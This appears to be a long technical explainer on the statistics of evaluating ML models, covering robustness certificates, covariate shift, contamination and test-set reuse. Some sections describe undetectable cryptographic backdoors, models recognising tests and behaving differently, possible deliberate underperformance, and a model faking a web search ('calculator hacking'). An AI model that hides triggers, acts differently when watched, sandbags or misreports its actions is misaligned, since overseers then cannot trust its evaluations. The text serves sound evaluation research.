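Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number. If f gives the winning class for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal distribution function. Cohen and colleagues proved this by looking for the classifier on which a shift of the input does the most damage, among all classifiers with the same vote share at x. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Moving the input a distance t lowers its vote share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which stays above one half as long as t is less than r. The radius is also the largest possible one for anyone who knows only the vote share.

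Averaging over the noise limits how fast the vote share can change. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The theorem therefore holds without any assumption about the network's design, and the number of samples required does not grow with the number of pixels.

Nobody can calculate the true vote share of a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

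1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a 99.9% lower confidence limit for the vote share with the exact binomial method.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise, report no certificate.

The second batch has to be new because the first was used to choose the class, and a class chosen for having many votes in a batch tends to have an inflated vote share there. If the noise level is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on the vote share is 98.9% and the radius is about 1.1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand pixel values by 8 each on a scale of 0 to 255.

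#### The limit on the radius

Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit for the vote share is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes, that limit is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. This cap applies even when f gives the same answer for every input, in which case the correct radius is infinite.

| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
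| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Increasing σ raises the limit, but noisier images are harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of the images, and both correct and certified at that radius on 49%. The best classifier for a radius of 3 was correct on 44%, and both correct and certified on 12%. These 2019 results come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

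#### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model g, not to the original model f. If f is wrong at a single image and right everywhere else, noisy copies of that image will practically never be identical to it, so g answers correctly there and can have a large certified radius. A company that certifies g but deploys f therefore has no certificate for the model its customers use.

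Deploying g takes more compute than deploying f because every prediction requires many runs of f. With 100 noisy copies, one ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The vote was too close to call on 12% of images with 100 copies, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker could also look for changes inside the certified radius that make the vote close, so that the system often declines to answer.

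The guarantee also covers only small changes around one image, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error. Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values, but it has no direct equivalent for the words in a customer's message. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions, which certify regions of different shapes, and several negative results about smoothing.

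#### Where the method stands

Smoothing was still a standard baseline in 2025. PT-LiRPA's evaluation compared the method with two probabilistic baselines, smoothing and an earlier method called PROVEN. On small image networks, PT-LiRPA certified changes up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN did and up to 2.26 times as large as smoothing did. But the larger changes do not by themselves make PT-LiRPA a better choice than smoothing, because PT-LiRPA uses sampled ranges to certify the original network, while smoothing certifies a different model.

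Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that certified robustness in general still faces significant obstacles to deployment. Practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing among certification schemes, and users who hear that a system has "guaranteed" robustness may expect more protection than the certificate provides.

Probabilistic certificates can also cover attacks on a model's training data, not just changes to its input. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) certifies how much an attacker can tamper with the training data before the final parameters might leave a safe set.

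### Robustness over a whole distribution

A local certificate does not establish how the model behaves around other images. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a model that gives more than one answer cannot be stable around every possible input, because some inputs are arbitrarily close to the boundary between two answers. The paper therefore lets the model return a special label for inputs it cannot certify.

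Sampling can produce a weaker global statement. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws random inputs and uses multilevel splitting to measure the local failure risk around some of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the risk around the others from the classifier's scores, so the overall result depends on the linear model's accuracy.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, avoid this step. They call a classifier approximately globally robust if few of its confident predictions are fragile. Write conf(x) for the classifier's confidence in its answer on x, and rob(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. For a chosen confidence κ and distance ρ, the definition is

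$$\Pr\left(\mathrm{rob}(X) < \rho \mid \mathrm{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\right) < \varepsilon.$$

It is "probably" approximate because the sample supports the statement only with confidence 1 − δ.

The procedure measures both numbers for every sampled image and plots the image as a point on a plane. The counterexamples for a given κ and ρ are the points with at least that confidence and less than that distance, so they form a corner-shaped area of the plane. With enough random images, the sample will very probably contain a point in every such area that has probability ε or more. If an area contains no sampled point, its probability must then be below ε. Because the areas are so simple, the required number of images does not depend on the image size or the network. It is the smallest s for which

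$$s \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon \ln 2}\left[\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\left(1 - e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\right)\right].$$

For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 989,534 images. If the evaluator had fixed κ and ρ in advance, about 53,000 images without a counterexample would have been enough. The other 936,000 are needed because the guarantee holds for all values of κ and ρ at once, which lets the evaluator choose them after seeing the data.

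The fragile share of confident predictions can be larger than ε. If only a share p_min of images reaches the confidence κ, the method guarantees that at most ε/p_min of those images are fragile. Blohm and colleagues set p_min to 0.01, so the million images show that at most 1% of the confident predictions are fragile. The method gives no limit for confidence levels that fewer than 1% of images reach.

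#### How well the guarantee held

Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters on handwritten digits and small photographs, in 230 runs. They then checked each guarantee on 10,000 separate test images. It held in 211 runs and was violated in 19, or 8%, compared with a stated error probability of 1%. Some of these violations may be due to chance in the test images, and most were slight. In the worst case, 1.7% of the confident predictions were fragile, while the guarantee allowed 1%.

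What the guarantee means depends on how rob(x) was measured, which these totals do not show. In 150 of the runs, the researchers searched for a nearby image with a different answer, using an attack that follows the network's gradients. This search can miss the nearest such image, so it may overestimate robustness. The guarantee then limits only how often this attack will succeed, and a stronger attack could succeed more often. The check on the test images could not reveal this, because it used the same attack. The other 80 runs used a formal verifier, which gives a distance that is certainly safe for each sampled image. The guarantee held in 78 of them. To save time, these runs used only 31,635 images and a weaker limit of 5%, but each still took about four hours for a network with 1.7 million parameters.

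The sampled images were not independent draws from the real distribution either. Blohm and colleagues produced them by adding noise to a limited set of validation images, and five of the 19 violations came from a single such set. They also prove how the limit changes when the two distributions differ. If no event's probability differs by more than Λ between them, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

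With their attack settings, a difference of 0.1 percentage points raises the limit on fragile predictions from 1% to 12%. A difference of half a percentage point raises it above 100%, so testing the million images provides no guarantee.

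## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

If an airline tests its chatbot on questions from March and releases it in December, the chatbot will receive a different mix of questions. An evaluator who knows how the mix has changed can still use the March results by correcting them for the change, provided that any given question would still get the same score.

### Reweighting the test scores

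Write D_test(x) and D_dep(x) for the probability of an input x in the test and in deployment. Their ratio is called the density ratio. Weighting each test score by it gives the failure probability in deployment:

$$p_{\text{dep}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}\left[w(x)\,C(x, f(x))\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{D_{\text{dep}}(x)}{D_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

This is the importance-sampling identity with the test distribution as the proposal, except that nobody chose that distribution to produce failures. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits Shimodaira (2000) with using the identity for shifted inputs.

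Suppose 10 of the airline's 1,000 test questions are about bereavement fares, but 20% of the questions in December will be. Each bereavement question then has a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each other question has a weight of 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81. If the chatbot fails on 3 of the 10 bereavement questions and 5 of the other 990, the raw failure rate is 0.8%, while the reweighted rate is 6.4%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted questions now dominate it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

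$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]},$$

which is 215 here instead of 1,000. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the same quantity, the mean square of the weights, controls the variance of the weighted loss when losses are bounded. But the effective sample size depends only on the weights, and it can be too optimistic when failures are concentrated among the heavily weighted inputs. The airline's 6.4% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is what 50 random December questions would give.

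The loss quickly becomes severe as the number of features grows. If 20 independent, normally distributed features each shift by half a standard deviation, 10,000 test inputs have an effective sample size of about 67. The evaluator also has to estimate the ratio, usually from data. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces the variance but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the analyst does not know, such as how severe the shift is. The evaluator can instead match only a few summary features, as *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) does for maps. The airline did this when it weighted by topic, and its estimate is wrong if December's bereavement questions are harder than March's.

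Reweighting doesn't help with inputs that the test could never have contained. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore assumes that every input possible in deployment is also possible in the test. Suppose the airline introduces a voucher scheme in November, and 5% of December's questions are about it. If the reweighted March scores give a failure rate of 2%, the true rate could be from about 2% to 7%, and more March questions would not narrow that range.

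### A trigger that is rare in the test

An intermediate case is an input that is possible in the test but so rare that the sample will probably miss it. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be in this case. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs. A random input is a trigger with probability ε in the test and a larger probability δ in deployment. If G is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, the unsafe model's risk in deployment is δG higher than the safe model's.

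The evaluator draws N random inputs from the test distribution and uses them to estimate the deployment risk. The lower bound on the error follows in three steps.

1. With probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, the sample contains no trigger. The two models then produce the same test record.
2. From the same record the evaluator makes the same estimate, which lies either above or below the midpoint between the two possible risks. It is therefore on the wrong side for one of the models. If each model is equally likely, the chance of being on the wrong side is at least (1 − ε)ᴺ/2.
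3. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δG/2.

Multiplying the last two quantities shows that, for at least one of the models, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat{R} - R_{\text{dep}}\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta G}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

For ε = 10⁻⁵, N = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and G = 1, this is 0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The true limit is at least twice as high, because when the records are identical, the two models' errors always add up to at least δG and so average at least δG/2. Deriving the limit through the midpoint gives only half of that average.

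An evaluator who sees no failures in these 10,000 inputs can correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate on test inputs is probably below 0.03%. The rate in deployment could still be 10%. Reweighting does not fix the estimate, even if the density ratio is known. Trigger inputs would have a weight of 10,000, which reduces the effective sample size to 10. The evaluator would probably not notice, because in a sample without triggers every weight is 0.9, and the effective sample size calculated from those weights is still 10,000. The test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including a trigger.

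The theorem describes a worst case and, as Srivastava acknowledges, does not imply that typical models have such triggers. One of his examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested almost entirely in dry weather and then sold to someone in a snowy region. An evaluator who thought of snow could test the car in it, but the theorem assumes that the evaluator only draws inputs at random from the test distribution.

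### When the evaluator can choose the inputs

Srivastava's next theorem lets the evaluator choose each input in light of the earlier outputs. To make this freedom useless, the proof places each possible input in the trigger set at random with probability ε. Every new input then has the same chance of being a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator picks it. The lower bound on the error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon G}{4}\,(1 - N\varepsilon).$$

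With the same numbers, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the previous bound. It is smaller because a set chosen at random also has an average share of ε among deployment inputs, so the unsafe model is hardly more dangerous than the safe one. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported the safe model's risk would be off by only 10⁻⁵ on average. The theorem shows that clever searching may not find such triggers, but it does not support the claim in Srivastava's abstract that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the deployment risk.

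To make the error large again, Srivastava needs triggers that are common in deployment and that the evaluator cannot construct. He uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings, and the model fails when the hidden function maps the second string to the first. Whoever produces the deployment inputs has the key and can make every one of them a trigger, so δ = 1. A random pair is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The result assumes that such functions exist, which is standard but unproven. It also requires that the evaluator cannot compute the hidden function. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any second string, compute the matching first one and see the model fail.

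If the evaluator knows nothing about the function, cryptography isn't needed to hide a failure. Suppose the model fails only on inputs that contain a certain random 128-bit password, and every deployment input contains it. A billion guesses would find the password with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. In both constructions, the deployment inputs contain information that the evaluator lacks. An evaluator with black-box access and a single deployment input would see the failure on the first run.

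#### Where the white-box advantage comes from

The final theorem concerns an evaluator with white-box access. This evaluator has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal values and guesses whether an input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers it flags and α₀ the share of other inputs it passes, and write γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The same correction as for an imperfect scorer turns the share of deployment inputs that the probe flags into an estimate of the share of triggers. Srivastava concludes that the evaluator can estimate the risk to within an error r, with failure probability η, from

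$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

deployment inputs and as many test inputs. The rarity of triggers in the test no longer appears in the formula, which seems to show that internal access solves the problem.

But this evaluator also gets deployment inputs, which the other two did not have. A black-box evaluator with the same inputs could run the model on them and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes ln(2/η)/(2r²) inputs, or about 18,000 for an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. For the same error and confidence, the white-box formula requires 1.2 million inputs of each kind, even with a probe that is right 95% of the time on both triggers and other inputs. The comparison between the theorems therefore mainly shows the value of deployment data, not of internal access.

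The white-box proof also has a gap. One step is supposed to recover the average loss on trigger inputs, but the algebra gives that loss multiplied by the share of inputs that are triggers.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The idea of a failure that only a key holder can produce comes from earlier work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier. They prove that a dishonest firm could use a digital signature scheme, which cryptographically shows who sent a message, to add a backdoor to any model. The altered model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Only the holder of the signing key can produce such a signature, so an evaluator with black-box access and realistic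 computing power will not find any input on which the original and altered models differ.

A signature check is a stronger obstacle than Srivastava's hidden function, because an evaluator who learns how the check works still can't forge a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a white-box result for a narrower class of models. For some methods that train on random features, the firm can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Internal access therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will find a planted failure. These proofs concern what a determined adversary could do, and they aren't evidence about models that companies train in good faith. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser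 and others on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

### How often models recognise tests

A model can treat test and deployment inputs differently even if nobody planted a trigger. Test inputs often have recognizable features, and a language model may use them to distinguish tests from deployment. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and measure it in three main ways.

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the transcripts of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. The model answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. They then computed each model's AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting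 ties as half, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than that developer's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar improvement with model size.

These scores depend on how the researchers ask and which transcripts they use. Some models' AUROC was up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen for each model. Which model wrote the replies in a real transcript should have made no difference, but it accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Asking about tests may also suggest the idea to the model. Li and colleagues regard their method as giving an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

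Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found much clearer separation in their own data, reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations from real use and from several standard tests. They also used two automatic monitors to check its written reasoning, one for statements that the model was in an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the answer. The replayed conversations in the table are real ones in which GPT-5.2 generated a new last reply.

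| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

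These classification rates imply an AUROC of about 0.97, well above the range in *EvalDetectBench*. The choice of conversations probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

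Written reasoning gives much lower rates of test recognition than direct questions do, and it probably misses cases. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared it with a third measure, taken from the activations of six open models. They computed the average difference between the activations for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used this difference as a direction for scoring other prompts. At the best layer of every model, the scores separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated across prompts. The activations may partly reflect other differences between chat messages and benchmark questions, so these scores do not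 prove that a model represents the idea of a test. But the result suggests that the absence of such signs in the output is weak evidence that the model has not recognized a test.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words. Different measures of evaluation awareness can also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, but results from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

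### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does not bias the estimate if the model behaves the same as it would otherwise. The evidence that behaviour changes is less precise than the evidence of recognition. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. These ratings are another model's interpretation of the reasoning, and they do not show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it had mistaken the test for a real request.

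Experiments that change a model's internal signals come closer to showing whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several, including two by Anthropic, in which strengthening or removing the signals associated with test recognition changed how safely the model behaved. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, conclude in a March 2026 post that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

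If a model detects that it is being tested, the results could be wrong in either direction. The model might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. On tests of ability, it might deliberately underperform or exploit how tests work to score higher.

Recognition breaks one of the conditions behind the guarantees, that test inputs come from the deployment distribution. The model is the same function f in both settings, but its output depends on features that are present in test inputs and rare in real ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a false refund rule in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 1% of those it classifies as real. With the recognition rates from the scheming tests, a test would measure a rate of 0.1%, while the rate in deployment would be about 0.95%. A sample of 10,000 test conversations would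 contain about one that the model classified as real, so its effective sample size for deployment would also be about one.

OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The revised card states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

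### Testing on deployment traffic

When test inputs do not resemble real ones, evaluators can use real inputs instead. Before releasing a new chatbot, the airline could take a random sample of conversations with the old one, cut each off after a customer's message, and have the new chatbot write the next reply. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They applied it to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models and used automatic graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

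The method largely removes the signs of a test. On all three measures of recognition, GPT-5.2's rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates for real ones.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts from deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content such as hate or harassment. Across three model changes, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts of exact rates were on average no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

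The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The inputs then matched the deployment distribution, but large errors remained, so they must have come from differences between the simulated and the real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in what users asked from one model to the next had a fairly small effect on the forecasts.

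#### Agents and outside evaluators

Deployment conditions are hardest to reproduce for agents, which edit files and call other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They used a third model to try to tell real and simulated continuations apart. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the second model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

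Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. They replayed about 100,000 of them through five OpenAI models. For the three newest models, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the situations in which those failures arise.

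#### What replayed traffic leaves out

Even a sample of real conversations covers only some kinds of use. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases. The simulation also covers only the next reply, not the user's response to it.

Rare failures are still as hard to find as in any other random sample. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for severe risks that seldom occur, although models recognise these tests most easily.

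Old traffic also lacks requests that nobody had a reason to make. If the airline's new chatbot can issue refunds itself, customers will ask it for refunds, and attackers will try to trick it into paying them. The old chatbot could only answer questions, so these requests had almost no chance of appearing in its conversations, and reweighting the old scores won't show how the new chatbot handles them.

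## Test data the model has seen or was selected on

Suppose the airline publishes its 1,000 test questions with the correct answers, and a developer builds a chatbot that returns the stored answer if a question is on that list and otherwise makes up a refund rule. It passes the whole test, so by the rule of three its failure probability is below 0.3%. Customers almost never use the exact wording of a test question, so in deployment it fails nearly every time.

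The interval fails because each score has expected value p only if the developer fixed the model f before the airline drew the question. For any one fixed model, 95% of random samples give an interval that contains its failure probability, but the samples that miss it can differ between models. After seeing any sample, a developer can build a model whose interval from that sample misses its failure probability.

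### Leaked test questions

Test questions can end up in training data by accident, because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published tests. Researchers call this contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination (copies of test questions), semantic-level contamination (rewordings of them) and domain-level contamination (other questions from about the same distribution). Only copies and rewordings invalidate the usual interval. If a developer trains on a random half of a benchmark and tests on the other half, the model is still independent of the test questions. The interval is therefore correct for questions of that type, though the score may overstate the model's ability on other tasks.

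The effect of training on test data depends on how often the test appears in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

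An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can compare a model's accuracy on the published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that has memorised the published text should do better on it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on small models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions increased the gap in accuracy between the originals and the rewordings by 18.7 percentage points compared with a clean model. Training only on the benchmark's official training questions had no clear effect (−1.2 points). The comparison with a clean model is necessary because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the rewordings.

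Across 47 public models, rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for GSM8K, a mathematics test, two of them fell by 10 and 17 places, so the method could have detected larger changes among the public models. But those models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and newer models may differ.

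The stable ranking is better supported than the claim that contamination has raised all the public models' scores. All the models would do worse on the rewordings if they had memorised the originals to the same degree, but also if the rewordings were harder.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Choosing a model by its test score can also make that score too high, even when no test question has leaked. Suppose the airline writes 1,000 versions of its chatbot's system prompt, each with a true failure rate of 3%. It tests every version on 1,000 questions and keeps the best. If the versions fail independently of one another, the winner will typically show about 14 failures, or 1.4%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that count is 0.8% to 2.3%, which excludes the true rate. In practice, different prompts for one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller.

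To correct for the selection, the airline can require all N intervals to be right at once. The chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality for n questions, it gives

$$\Pr\left(\text{some } |\hat{p}_j - p_j| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}} \ \text{ at 95\% confidence.}$$

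For 1,000 questions, the half-width is 4.3 points with one candidate, 7.3 points with 1,000, and 9.4 points with a million. It grows slowly because N, the number of candidates, appears inside a logarithm. The bound holds even if the candidates' failures are correlated.

The airline could instead choose a winner on 500 questions and test only that winner on the other 500, which gives a half-width of 6.1 points. With more than 40 candidates, this is narrower than the half-width the union bound gives on all 1,000 questions. However, the airline chooses the winner using only half the questions.

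#### Certified prompt selection

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the union bound to choose prompts for guardrails, which are filters that block attacks on an AI system. Their guardrail is a language model that follows a system prompt to decide whether to block each input or reply. They want a prompt that lets through as much harmless material as possible while missing no more than a set share of attacks. Their simpler method, CPS, has four steps.

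1. Generate 20 prompts from training data.
2. Run each prompt on separate certification data, and compute an upper Clopper-Pearson limit on its missed-attack rate. To have 90% confidence in all 20 limits together, use 99.5% confidence for each.
3. Discard every prompt whose limit is above the target.
4. From the rest, choose the prompt that lets through the most harmless examples.

The guarantee covers all the remaining prompts at once, so the choice in step 4 can't invalidate it. But each prompt must therefore pass a stricter test. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification. With a target of 10%, a prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) and still pass, whereas a single prompt chosen in advance could miss nine. In 4 of 12 settings, CPS found no prompt it could certify.

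### Reusing a test set

This form of the union bound requires the list of candidates to be fixed before the test. Developers more often test one version, look at the score and then decide what to try next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much using the test set to choose features can inflate the test score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then built a classifier that predicts the label by a vote over 500 of these features. It scored over 63% on the test set, although Hoeffding's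 half-width for 10,000 examples is only 1.4 points.

About 500 of the 10,000 features pass the filter by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels. Together they shift the vote by about a third of a standard deviation toward the correct label, so its expected accuracy on the test set is Φ(0.34), or about 63%.

Limiting how much the developer learns from the test set is one way to reduce such errors. Suppose the developer gets ten yes-or-no answers from it and nothing else in the process depends on it. At most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models can result, so the union bound gives a half-width of 7.3 points for 1,000 questions. If the developer instead sees the exact number of failures after each of ten tests, there are 1,001¹⁰ possible records and the half-width is 19 points. A developer who has seen the answers to 1,000 true/false questions could have built any of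 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answer tables. The half-width is then 59 points, so the score gives almost no information about the model.

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method limits what the developer learns about the test set. It compares a model's average scores on the training and test sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. Thresholdout prevented the false improvement in the coin-flip experiment, though with settings that the proof does not cover. In theory, it can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as not too many of them reveal overfitting. For arbitrary adaptive queries, the group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), gives an efficient method that needs a sample size proportional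 to the square root of the number of queries, and reports that this is nearly the best an efficient method can do.

Jawad and colleagues use a later version of this idea in their second method, CRISP, which rewrites prompts using earlier certification results. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings. The researchers also repeated one experiment on 50 random splits of the data with a 20% target. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 prompts missed less than 20% of the attacks in the final test. They missed 9% on average, so the method is quite conservative, which can lead it to block harmless inputs. In one setting with a 10% target, CRISP's prompt let through only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 84% for CPS's.

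### A retest of image classifiers

Reusing a test set may do much less damage in practice than it can in theory. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

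They divided each change into three parts. Write L_S for the error rate on the old test set S, L_D for the error rate on the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new versions. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The difference in a model's accuracy between the old and new test sets comes from adapting the model to the old test images, differences between the two distributions, and chance in the new sample. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point.

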